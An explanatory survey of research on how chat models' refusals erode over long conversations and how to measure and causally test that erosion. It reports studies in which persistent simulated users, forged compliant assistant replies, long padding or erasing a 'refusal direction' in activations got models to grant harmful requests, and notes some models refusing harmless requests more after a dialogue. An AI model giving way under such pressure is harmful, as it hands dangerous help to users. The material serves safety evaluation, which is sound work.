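# How refusals in chat models weaken over a conversation, and how to test for it

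## What it means for refusals to weaken during a conversation

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages in a conversation. Developers also train the model to decline requests that their policies prohibit, such as requests for help building weapons, and a reply that declines such a request is called a refusal. Safety tests usually open the conversation with a harmful request and count how often the model refuses. Some models that do well on these tests grant the same request later in a conversation. Erosion occurs when a model becomes less likely to refuse the same request as the conversation grows, without new facts that justify granting it.

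Developers have seen the problem in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation gets longer. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the decline in three models that anyone can download. To provoke failures, they had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing one harmful aim. An automatic classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. The safe-response rate, the share of replies at a given point labelled safe, was 85–100% at the first reply, 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first. (The study counts single messages and calls these depths 1, 11 and 101.) The study used only two harmful prompts and a simulated user who never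 gave up, so these figures show that the decline can happen, but not how common it is.

### What the model receives at each turn

A chat model is autoregressive, meaning it produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that makes software developers use to run open models, explains that a chat is also just a sequence of tokens. Before each reply, the software joins all the messages into one text, with markers that show where each speaker's message begins and ends. It often adds a last marker to open the model's reply, and the model then continues the text.

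A turn is one user message together with the model's reply, and the dialogue history is all earlier messages. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, formalise the process in two lines, which in words come to:

reply(t) = model(history(t − 1) + message(t))

history(t) = history(t − 1) + message(t) + reply(t)

A chat model's input for its first reply is one message. For its third reply, the input is five messages, three from the user and two from the model, and for its fifty-first it is 101 messages. Late in a conversation, nearly half of the messages in the input are therefore the model's own earlier replies.

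The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during a conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the interface keeps nothing between requests by default, so the developer's program sends the full history every time. A newer option stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers instead. The history can include assistant messages written by the developer rather than Claude.

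Researchers often speak of a "state" that builds up over a conversation, but any such state is a function of the text. If two conversations have identical text, the model gives the same probabilities for the next reply, whoever wrote the text, though random sampling can still make the actual replies differ. Li, Zhang and colleagues use the language of hidden states, but they treat the state as an analytical construct and intervene only on the dialogue history. Testing a finished product is more complicated because the input may include text that the user never sees. For example, ChatGPT can draw on short notes about earlier conversations in rare, high-risk cases, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

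### How developers train refusal

Developers first train a base model to predict text and then fine-tune it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Refusal comes mostly from the fine-tuning. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared models from both stages and found that base models hardly ever refuse, while their fine-tuned versions refuse reliably. Fine-tuning also made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

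*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models to refuse. The developer sorts requests into safe and unsafe by the user's apparent intent, and trains the model to comply fully with the safe ones and decline the rest. The model first learns from examples of good reasoning and good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then a scoring system rewards the better replies it produces (reinforcement learning). The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the reply rather than the request. The reward is h × s, where h measures how helpful the reply is and s measures how well it keeps to the policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A detailed answer to a forbidden question might have h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A refusal that gives its reasons and points to something useful might have h = 0.5 and s = 1, for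 a reward of 0.5.

A model with the newer training may give a partial, high-level answer where an older model would have declined outright. If the policy permits that answer, a lower count of outright refusals does not mean the model is less safe.

Most of this training uses short examples, typically one harmful prompt and one reply, as Salmani and Lewis point out. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a good score on such examples does not by itself guarantee anything about long conversations. Two models can behave identically on every training prompt, and so have the same training loss, while one might always be safe and the other always unsafe on histories that training never covered. Their expected numbers of unsafe replies over a conversation of T turns would then differ by T. The proof does not predict that any given model will fail. The paper also derives a bound that holds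 if enough of the dangerous contexts share their harmful intent with some training prompt, the model's behaviour carries over from one to the other, and the training does not raise the risk elsewhere.

Safety training on single prompts seems to carry over only partly to longer conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images, and found that those with only single-turn safety training looked very safe on isolated prompts but became much less safe over several turns.

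One likely reason refusals weaken is in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt to examples in its input without changing its weights. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, will probably translate the fourth. Earlier replies in a conversation can serve as examples in the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that earlier refusals in a conversation make later ones more likely, and they argue that compliant replies encourage further compliance. Salmani and Lewis name two other possible reasons, a tendency to accommodate users' positions and uneven attention to different parts of a long input. Their experiment does not distinguish between these mechanisms.

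### The refusal direction

Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its processing before it replies. At each layer of the network, an activation, which is a long list of numbers, represents each token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to find refusal in these activations, and studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction for every layer and each template token after the instruction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate prompts. Erasing that direction from the activations made models answer harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

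Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, use the same subtraction but sort the prompts by what the model did with them:

r = (mean activation on refused prompts) − (mean activation on answered prompts)

This version is better for studying erosion. When a harmful request comes first, the two ways of sorting should give nearly the same result, because the models that Arditi and colleagues tested refused nearly all such requests. They differ when the model answers a harmful request, which is the case that matters here.

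The projection condenses an activation h into one number, how far it points along r:

projection = (h · r) / |r|

The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products, and |r| is the length of r. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the refused prompts average (5, 2) and the answered prompts average (2, −2), then r = (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. If a harmful request at the first turn gives the activation (4, 2), its projection is (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 4.0. The average refused prompt has a projection of 4.6, and the average answered prompt has one of −0.4. If the same request ten turns later gives the activation (3, 0), the projection is 9 / 5 = 1.8, slightly nearer to the answered average than to the refused one.

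The projection doesn't change when an activation moves at right angles to r. The activations (8, −1) and (4, 2) are far apart, for example, but both have a projection of 4.0. Epifantsev and colleagues instead report cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of the activation and gives 0.50 for the first and 0.89 for the second. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether a model has "moved away from refusal" because they use different measures. Using a single direction is also a simplification, since Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

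### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of erosion often conflate three claims, none of which implies the others. The first is that refusals become rarer as conversations get longer. The second is that some measure inside the model, such as the projection, drifts steadily from turn to turn. The third is that the model's behaviour changes suddenly from refusing to complying.

The refusal rate across many conversations can fall gradually even when each conversation changes abruptly. Suppose 100 conversations each switch permanently from refusing to complying, ten at turn 2, ten at turn 3, and so on up to turn 11. The refusal rate then falls by ten points a turn. A model's internal state can also drift gradually while its replies change abruptly. If the two-number model above refuses whenever the projection is higher than 2, and the projection goes 4.0, 3.4, 2.8, 2.2, 1.6 over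 five turns, the model refuses four times and then answers. If the projection had stopped falling at 2.2, the model would have refused every time, and the drift would not have been visible in its replies.

Li, Zhang and colleagues report both a monotonic drift (one that never reverses) and abrupt transitions in the same model, and add that a safety failure does not require gradual erosion. These findings can all be true, but someone who cites the paper for "refusals erode" should say which one they mean.

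Failure rates can also fall after rising. *TAF-MED* (2026) studied 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third reply.

The share of conversations with at least one failure cannot show whether failures become more frequent in later turns, because it grows with conversation length even if the model does not weaken. The hazard is the chance of a first failure at a given turn, among conversations that have not yet failed. If the hazard stays at 2%, the chance of at least one failure in 50 turns is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. In *TAF-MED*, 71.6% of conversations contained an unsafe reply somewhere, a higher share than at any single turn.

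An average over turns has the opposite fault, because it can hide a real decline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports that the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across conversation turns and harm categories. The average would be the same whether the rate stayed at 88.9% or fell from 100% to 90% to 76.7% over three turns.

### When a changed answer is not erosion

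Suppose a model refuses to say which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. The user then explains that they look after a school storeroom and want to keep those products apart. If the developer's policy permits safety information for that purpose, the model should now answer, because the user has supplied a relevant fact. It would be erosion if the model answered after the user had only repeated the question five times or chatted about football for an hour.

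Many cases fall between these because the model usually cannot check what a user claims. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE* (a different method with the same name), list claims of authority and academic purpose among their cues of manipulation. They also trained their model on 600 harmless conversations about sensitive topics so that it would not refuse everyone who gives a reason. Before each reply, their model scores both an innocent and a hostile reading of the whole conversation. Whether a stated purpose counts depends on the developer's policy. An investigator would do well to settle this before looking at any replies, because afterward it is too easy to call a change erosion or to excuse it.

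Earlier messages can also justify more caution. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice when signs of distress or harmful intent earlier in a conversation change the meaning of a later request that looks ordinary. In the company's internal tests of long conversations, safe-response performance improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. So developers want replies to depend on the history. The problem is when replies also depend on parts of the history that carry no relevant information, such as repetition or length.

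The phrase "the same request" in the definition also needs care. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which o3, an OpenAI model with the older refusal training, answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a request for the same information when the wording hinted at harm. Neither request came after any earlier conversation. If a request's wording changes during a conversation, the wording alone may therefore explain some of the change in the replies.

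### The questions to answer, in order

Anyone who wants to show that a model's refusals eroded, or to judge someone else's claim that they did, has to answer these questions. The order matters because explaining a change is of little use until someone has shown that it is a failure.

1. Given everything the user has said, does the developer's policy still call for a refusal at the later turn?
2. Does the chance of refusing the same request fall from turn to turn, and by how much compared with putting that request first?
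3. Does the dialogue history cause the fall, or does something else that changed along the way?
4. Does a measure inside the model, such as the projection on the refusal direction, change along with the behaviour?
5. Within single conversations, is the change gradual or sudden?
6. Does the result hold for other models, other topics and other kinds of conversation?
7. What detects or limits the erosion, and how many harmless requests does the model refuse as a result?

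## Measuring refusal turn by turn

To show that refusals erode, an investigator has to estimate how likely a model is to refuse the same request at several points in a conversation, and compare each estimate with how likely it is to refuse when the request comes first. The results depend on design choices that are usually not apparent from a headline figure.

### Choices in the design

Papers count turns differently. *TAF-MED* counts a user message and its reply as one turn. Salmani and Lewis count each message separately, starting from 0, and call its position both its "depth" and its "turn", so the message at an odd depth d is reply number (d + 1) / 2. Their "101 turns" would be about half as many by *TAF-MED*'s count.

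The cleanest test repeats a request word for word, because an investigator who rewords it at each turn can't tell how much of a change is due to the turn. Neither study does this. Salmani and Lewis's simulated user keeps the same aim but rewords each message, and the follow-ups in *TAF-MED* pursue the first request in a new form. Among the *TAF-MED* conversations that began with a safe reply, the share of unsafe second replies ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the type of follow-up. That 58-point gap is wider than the 37-point rise between the first and second turns, though some of it may come from the medical scenarios, since the researchers didn't assign the types at random.

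Repeating the exact request also has a drawback, because the second time the model reads it, the history already contains the request and the earlier answer. One way to avoid this is to copy the conversation at, say, turns 5, 10 and 20, make the request only in the copies, and discard each copy afterward, so that the main conversation never contains the request.

It also helps to draw many replies from each copy, since models usually choose their words partly at random. One reply shows only whether the model refused that time, whereas 100 replies estimate a refusal rate of 90% with a standard error of 3 percentage points. *TAF-MED* set the randomness to zero where providers allowed it and collected one reply per turn, so its percentages measure the share of 500 scenarios a model handled safely, not the chance that it refuses a given request.

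The test also needs user messages, which can come from a fixed script or a simulated user. A fixed script, as in *TAF-MED*, gives every model the same messages, although the histories still differ because they contain each model's own replies. A simulated user can react to the model's replies as a person would, but then the pressure on the model may change during the conversation along with the model's behaviour.

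Finally, researchers must decide whether to end each conversation at the first failure. Continuing can show whether the model recovers, but after a failure the model is replying to a history that contains its own unsafe answer. Both studies let conversations continue. This is probably the better choice as long as the researchers publish all the labels for each conversation in order, since anyone can then cut the sequences off at the first failure.

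### Salmani and Lewis's long conversations

Salmani and Lewis tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. They used two prompts, a request for specialised medical advice and a request for dangerous information about weapons.

In the shorter experiment, the model wrote two alternative replies to the opening message, the simulated user wrote two alternative answers to each of those, and so on to depth 11. A full tree contains 2^11 = 2,048 conversations of six model replies each, and the researchers generated ten trees for every pairing of model and prompt. They call the trees exhaustive because they judged every reply in them, though two alternatives are a small part of what a model might write. The number of branches doubles with every message, so for the longer experiment they used unbranched conversations, 2,500 per pairing, and followed each to depth 101.

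| Model | Request | Safe at reply 1 | Safe at reply 6 | Safe at reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe-response rate fell in every row. On average, it dropped by 47 percentage points between replies 1 and 6, and by another 19 points over the next 45 replies. Salmani and Lewis put the start of the decline at depth 3 or 4, around the second reply. A six-turn test would therefore have found most of the decline for this kind of persistent user.

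The first-reply rates are uncertain because each row has only 20 first replies, two from each of ten trees. The paper lists the same first-reply rates for the longer experiment. A model that was safe 90% of the time would still produce 20 safe replies out of 20 in about 12% of such tests, so the true rate behind a reported 100% could be lower. This uncertainty is much too small to explain a fall to 61% or below. At reply 6 there are 20,480 replies per row, but they are far from independent, because neighbouring branches share most of their history and every branch in a row starts from the same prompt.

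Conversations continued after a failure, so the last column mixes new failures with old ones. A published safe-response rate of 28% could mean that 72% of conversations failed early and never recovered, or that all of them kept switching between safe and unsafe replies.

The simulated user is harder to assess. Salmani and Lewis had the same model play both roles so that neither side would be more capable, but the user therefore changes with each model tested. Gemma's figures might be low because it gives in easily as the assistant or because it is good at insisting as the user, and the study can't separate the two. Salmani and Lewis say they did not set out to rank the models.

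They checked whether the decline came from the simulated user becoming more aggressive. The same classifier labelled a growing share of the user's messages safe, and after depths 30 to 40 that share stayed near or above 50% for much of the conversation, while the model's safe-response rate kept falling. They conclude that the latest message alone doesn't explain the decline and that the accumulated history probably matters. But they also point out that a follow-up that looks harmless in isolation can still pursue the harmful aim. Experiments that alter the history are a better way to determine whether it matters.

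### Errors by the judge

Every figure in the table comes from one automatic judge, Llama Guard 4. A safe reply isn't always a refusal, since an off-topic reply also counts as safe. Refusal rates and safety rates can therefore rank models differently. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 9,415 Chinese requests. Kimi-K2.5 used refusal phrases in 31.7% of its replies and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 11.9%, yet 28.4% of Kimi's replies were unsafe, compared with 23.6% of DeepSeek's.

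Searching for refusal phrases is the easiest way to judge replies, but it can be very inaccurate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, provoked failures in three open models and scored the results in several ways. For one method of provoking failures, the phrase search counted 96.0% of the cases as failures, while a language model that read the replies counted 2.7%. Of the 50 replies they examined from one model, 31 merely restated the request.

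Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for what judge error does to a measured rate. Let u be the true share of unsafe replies, c the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. On average,

measured unsafe rate = c × u + f × (1 − u) = f + (c − f) × u

If c and f stay constant during the conversation, the measured change equals the change in u multiplied by (c − f). An imperfect judge of this kind therefore understates a real decline but can't produce a false one.

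Yang and colleagues measured these error rates for Llama Guard 4 on replies to adversarially reworded requests. It caught 43% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 8% of the safe ones. At those rates, a true rise in unsafe replies from 10% to 60% would look like a rise from 12% to 29%. The rates must have been different in Salmani and Lewis's study, because a judge with Yang and colleagues' rates would on average label at most 43% of replies unsafe, and theirs labelled 56–85% unsafe at reply 51. Yang and colleagues used single requests in Chinese. On Salmani and Lewis's long conversations, the judge evidently catches more of the unsafe replies, wrongly flags more of the safe ones, or both. Salmani and Lewis left a comparison with human labels to future work.

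The more serious worry is that c or f changes from turn to turn. Suppose that 10% of replies are unsafe throughout and the judge catches 90% of them. If the conversation looks increasingly hostile to the judge, and its false alarms therefore rise from 5% to 40% of safe replies, the measured unsafe rate climbs from 13.5% to 45% even though the model's behaviour doesn't change. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the surrounding conversation may sway the judge. They mention comparing labels based on the whole conversation with labels based on one turn, but give no figures.

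High overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on each. It still measures failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A judge's mistakes could differ in the same way between the first and twentieth turns of a conversation.

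To check for this, people can label a sample of replies from every turn. In *TAF-MED*, two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations. The automatic judge, GPT-4o, agreed with their final labels on 96.2% of first replies and 93.2% of both second and third replies, so a change in the judge's accuracy is unlikely to explain the large rise at the second turn. The judge caught 531 of the 582 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 618, so it slightly undercounted unsafe replies. It did worse on rare sequences, identifying seven of the 11 conversations in which the physicians found two safe replies followed by an unsafe one.

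Other judges have done much worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with 6,642 human labels on replies from adversarial tests, and on average they were only slightly more accurate than chance. The test was hard because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most plain refusals. For some requests, nearly all the judges agreed and were still wrong, so adding more automatic judges does not replace the need for human labels.

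### Why a count of failed conversations misleads

Papers often report the share of conversations in which the model failed to refuse at least once. This share grows with conversation length even when the model's refusals do not weaken. For example, if a model has a constant 10% chance of complying with each request, the chance of at least one failure over ten independent requests is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Making one request in each of ten separate conversations would give the same chance of at least one failure.

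The resampling objection is that a long conversation may look dangerous only because it gives the model more chances to fail. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once each, and none of their judges counted a failure. When they repeated each request 100 times, unchanged, their language-model judge counted at least one failure for half of the requests. Some of the flagged replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and judging 100 replies also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

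Chouldechova and colleagues found much the same with 160 requests from an earlier study, which had reported that the same model failed on 31% of them at the first attempt. When they tried each request 50 times, with unusually random sampling, the model failed at least once on 83%. The best of the earlier study's 17 methods for provoking failures had reached 88%. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the teams used different judges, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of the requests were not really harmful. Still, anyone who attributes a high failure rate to a sophisticated method or a long conversation should first show that it produces more failures than simply repeating the request.

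The same caution applies to tests that use whole conversations. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated ways of provoking failures over several turns. Allowing fewer attempts lowered most of the failure rates, by up to 36 percentage points, and requiring three judges to agree lowered all of them, by 5 to 69 points.

Judge errors also accumulate over a conversation. If a judge wrongly flags 8% of safe replies and its errors are independent, a conversation of 51 safe replies has about a 99% chance of at least one false alarm.

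A cumulative rate can rise just because a longer conversation allows more attempts. To check for this, a researcher can open as many fresh conversations with the request as there were turns in the long one, then compare the two totals. The refusal rate at each turn doesn't have this problem, because each reply counts once and extra turns don't raise it. Salmani and Lewis's safe-response rate is measured per turn, so the decline they found isn't just an effect of more attempts, though the measure may have other weaknesses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends publishing the rate per attempt next to the cumulative one and fixing the number of attempts before testing.

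### Hazard and survival

The hazard escapes the objection too, because each conversation leaves the count after its first failure. Its companion is survival, the share of conversations that have had no failure up to and including that turn:

hazard(t) = first failures at turn t / conversations with no failure before turn t

survival(t) = (1 − hazard(1)) × (1 − hazard(2)) × … × (1 − hazard(t))

*TAF-MED* lists how many conversations followed each possible sequence of labels, which is enough to work out both.

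| Turn | Not yet failed | First failures | Hazard | Survival | All unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1,054 | 26.4% | 73.7% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 2,946 | 1,585 | 53.8% | 34.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 1,361 | 225 | 16.5% | 28.4% | 53.1% |

At the third turn, 53.1% of replies were unsafe, but the hazard was only 16.5%. Of the 2,122 unsafe replies, 1,897 came from conversations that had already failed, which the hazard excludes. The hazard measures how likely a model is to give its first unsafe reply at that turn, while the 53.1% measures how often users receive unsafe answers.

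The conversations most likely to fail drop out of the count first, which lowers the hazard even if each conversation's chance of failing stays the same. The fall from 53.8% to 16.5% therefore doesn't show that models become firmer. Suppose that half of all conversations have a 40% chance of failing at each turn and the other half a 2% chance. The hazard is 21% at the first turn, 16% at the second and 12% at the third, only because the first group makes up a shrinking share of the conversations that remain.

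Something similar happened in *TAF-MED*. Every model started with 500 conversations, but by the third turn Grok 4.3 had 334 that had not yet failed and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 41. Their hazards at that turn were 3.6% and 65.9%, so the pooled hazard of 16.5% describes neither model. Both hazards were also lower than at the second turn (21.6% and 88.9%), though the follow-ups differed from turn to turn. It's safest to calculate the hazard separately for each model and, where there is enough data, for each request. A rising hazard is stronger evidence for erosion than a falling hazard is against it, because the early loss of fragile conversations lowers the hazard at later turns.

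Most tests stop after a set number of turns. If a conversation has not failed by then, we know only that its first failure would come later, if at all. Statisticians call such a conversation censored. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate survival, is the product above, and it counts each conversation only for the turns observed. *SaFeR-Steer* used it for conversations of up to ten turns, counting a failure when a safety score from −3 to 3 first fell below 2. The models with the paper's multi-turn safety training lasted longer than the base models. On several test sets, the base models failed in more than half of the conversations before the limit.

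To compare conditions, such as two topics or two kinds of user, researchers can fit a regression to the hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) did this for a different event, the step at which an AI agent first made a claim that ended its task. In its model, the log-odds of the hazard equal a baseline for each step plus an amount for each condition:

log(hazard / (1 − hazard)) = baseline(t) + effect of the conditions

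If the hazard is 10% and a condition adds 0.69 to the log-odds, the odds double and the hazard becomes 18%. In a study of refusals, erosion would appear as a baseline that rises with t. If each turn has its own baseline, the researcher doesn't have to assume in advance that the risk rises steadily, or at all.

### Gradual and abrupt changes of topic

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) used these methods to study which conversations fail sooner. They took exam-style questions that nine models had first answered correctly, and followed each with up to eight messages pressing the model to change its answer. The event they timed was the first wrong answer, so they measured inconsistency rather than the loss of refusals.

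They computed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for each user message. The distance between consecutive embeddings measured how abruptly the user changed direction, and the sum of these distances up to a given turn measured gradual, accumulated change. They call both measures "semantic drift", but both describe only the user's messages and give no information about the model's activations.

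Abrupt shifts were associated with a much higher risk of error. For GPT-4o, each one-unit rise in distance multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. Accumulated change was associated with a lower risk, and with an expected time to the first error that was 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the model. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that chat models adapt to gradual shifts in a conversation, and note that two kinds of statistical model gave the same result.

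I would not lean heavily on the protective effect.

The same paper reports that conversations in the top quarter for accumulated change lasted a median of 4.2 rounds, against 7.8 or more for low-risk conversations. This is the opposite of what we would expect if accumulated change were protective. Accumulated change also takes time to build up, so a conversation that fails at the second round will have little of it. Wherever the analysis uses one total per conversation, longer conversations will therefore tend to have higher totals, whether or not gradual change protects against failure.

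The finding about abrupt shifts is less open to this problem, but it is narrow. The follow-ups came from eight fixed kinds of pushback, such as appeals to emotion or expert opinion, so an abrupt shift was probably more often a new style of pressure than a new subject. A separate test, with the first lost refusal as the event, would be needed to show whether a sudden change of subject makes a model more likely to grant a request it should refuse.

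## Testing whether the earlier conversation causes the change

To test whether the earlier conversation makes a model refuse less often, an investigator keeps the final request fixed, changes only what comes before it, and compares the replies. A falling refusal rate alone does not show this effect, because rewording or extra attempts may explain the fall.

### Changing the history and nothing else

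This kind of experiment is easier with a chat model than with a person, because an investigator can put the same request to the same model after two different histories, as many times as needed, and can write the histories by hand. For each request,

effect of the history = refusal rate after the history − refusal rate with no history

and the average over many requests estimates the overall effect. A negative number means that the history weakens refusal.

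*DailySafe* (2026), a test of how models handle everyday hazards, edited one earlier user message in each of 60 conversations and left the final request, the images and the model's earlier replies unchanged. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user says the vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. Four models answered each version three times. They went along with the user's plan in 3–17% of trials when the earlier message left the danger in place, and in 71–85% when it removed the danger. The history caused the difference, but this is not erosion, because the edited message changed whether the plan was safe.

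The final request has to stay the same word for word, because changing the request can itself change whether a model refuses. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took 265 requests that models sometimes refused, all for something usable such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions on all four attempts, with no earlier conversation before either version.

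Jordan's main experiment has two other features worth copying. First, the judges saw only the final request and the reply, so the earlier turns could not sway them, which is one of the main worries about automatic judges. Second, the experiment used many requests, which reduced the margin of error more than repeating each request did. For one model, repeating each of 60 requests ten times instead of once narrowed the margin only from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points. With ten repetitions throughout, going from 10 requests to 60 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7 points. The effect of the same kind of history varies a lot between requests, so repeating one request many times doesn't measure the effect on the others.

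### Length and content

The simplest hypothesis is that a long input weakens refusal whatever it contains. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports tests on open models in which the input included irrelevant text, either essays or meaningless filler, at lengths from 512 to 131,072 tokens. For most models, the failure rate did not rise steadily with length. With essays, Llama-3.2-3B failed 7% of the time at 512 tokens, 32% at 2,048 and 9% at 131,072. Qwen2.5-72B peaked at 29% with 8,192 tokens and also ended at 9%. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which stayed below 14% up to 65,536 tokens and then jumped to 68%.

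Content mattered even when length was equal, at least for the larger model. At 8,192 tokens, Qwen2.5-72B failed 29% of the time after essays and 4% after meaningless filler. For Llama-3.2-3B, the two kinds of text gave similar results at most lengths. These models are small or old by current standards, so the numbers matter less than the irregular pattern. A single tendency for long inputs to weaken refusals would not produce that pattern.

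Very long inputs can make low scores hard to interpret. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) put up to 200,000 tokens of padding before tasks from AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents will carry out harmful jobs. In preliminary runs, performance began to drop markedly at about 100,000 tokens and soon approached zero. The scores gave credit for partial progress and took refusals into account, so a low score could mean that the model refused or that it lost track of the task. Anyone testing conversations of this length should report refusals separately from the ability to do the work, so that a model too confused to help isn't mistaken for a safe one.

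Each extra turn adds text to the conversation and also gives the user another chance to press. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), one model spent five turns trying to get another to write a persuasive essay against a scientific consensus. Across 540 conversations, 6% had produced such an essay after one turn, 22% after two, 26% after three and about 28% after five. Among conversations that had not yet produced one, about 17% did so at the second turn, 5% at the third and between 1% and 2% at each of the last two. On Holocaust denial, the cumulative rate stayed at or near zero throughout.

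If length alone weakened refusals, the fourth and fifth turns should have had a larger effect. But the conversations that remained by then were the ones with the firmest refusals, so the falling hazard understates the effect of the later turns. The paper predicts, without testing it, that ten or more turns would probably change little on the topics where refusals held. In Salmani and Lewis's longer conversations, however, the safe-response rate was still falling after the sixth reply.

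### The model's own earlier replies

A model's own earlier replies might act as examples for its next one. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forged replies. It used 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests, in which either the same help could serve good or bad ends or it was unclear whether the user had permission. Eight models received each request alone, after two forged replies that accepted an earlier copy of it, and after two that refused one.

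The models complied fully 75.3% of the time with no history, 81.0% after the acceptances and 57.8% after the refusals. Of the 400 pairings of model and request, 106 ended in full compliance after acceptances but not after refusals, and only 13 showed the reverse. The refusals' effect was more than twice as large as the acceptances' on the log-odds scale, which allows for the fact that a rate of 75% has more room to fall than to rise. That fact could still explain part of the difference in percentage points.

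A smaller test with 20 requests kept the histories equal in length, so length can't explain the differences in compliance. Compliance was 42% after refusals, 68% after acceptances of an unrelated task and 77% after acceptances of the same task. Agreeing to an unrelated task is no evidence about whether the next request is legitimate, so the 26-point gap between the first two figures comes from history that should not have affected the response. The test doesn't show whether the unrelated acceptances raised compliance or the refusals lowered it.

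These findings don't quite amount to erosion, because the requests were ambiguous and a developer's policy would not clearly call for refusing them. Yang, Hong and colleagues also counted partial help and replies blocked by a provider's filter as non-compliance, so a change in their figures could come from the filter rather than the model.

They also found that more conversation can make models less helpful. In a test with 75 requests, each dialogue went through the task in stages and ended with a request for another version. Full compliance fell from 74.2% when the request was sent alone to 57.2% after the dialogue. Even for plainly harmless requests, it fell from 199 to 180 out of 200. Some models apparently reacted to the history itself. Of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. However,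 the final request was worded and formatted differently from the version sent alone, so the history may not account for the whole drop.

Forged replies show how a conversation's history can affect a model's later answers, but the model's real replies might have less effect. To isolate the effect of real replies, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations about ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and coding. They replayed the user's messages with every earlier model reply replaced by a one-word acknowledgement, and the model then wrote a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the final score rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

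Replacing the replies also shortened the history, so for 264 conversations the researchers repeated the acknowledgement until it matched the length of each original reply. The gain was 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, so it came from removing the content rather than from shortening the history. The study measured task performance, not refusal, but the same design would work well for conversations in which refusals weaken. If refusals returned once neutral text replaced the model's replies, the replies were at least partly responsible. If refusals did not return, the user's messages would be the more likely cause. Replaying fixed user messages doesn't capture how a real user would have reacted to different replies.

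The same researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements made no difference. Some improvement was likely by chance alone, because the researchers made about six attempts per conversation and chose conversations that had gone badly. They therefore also reran some conversations from one model without editing them, a control that studies of refusal need too, and found that the edits improved results by more than rerunning did.

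### Earlier refusals and harmless questions

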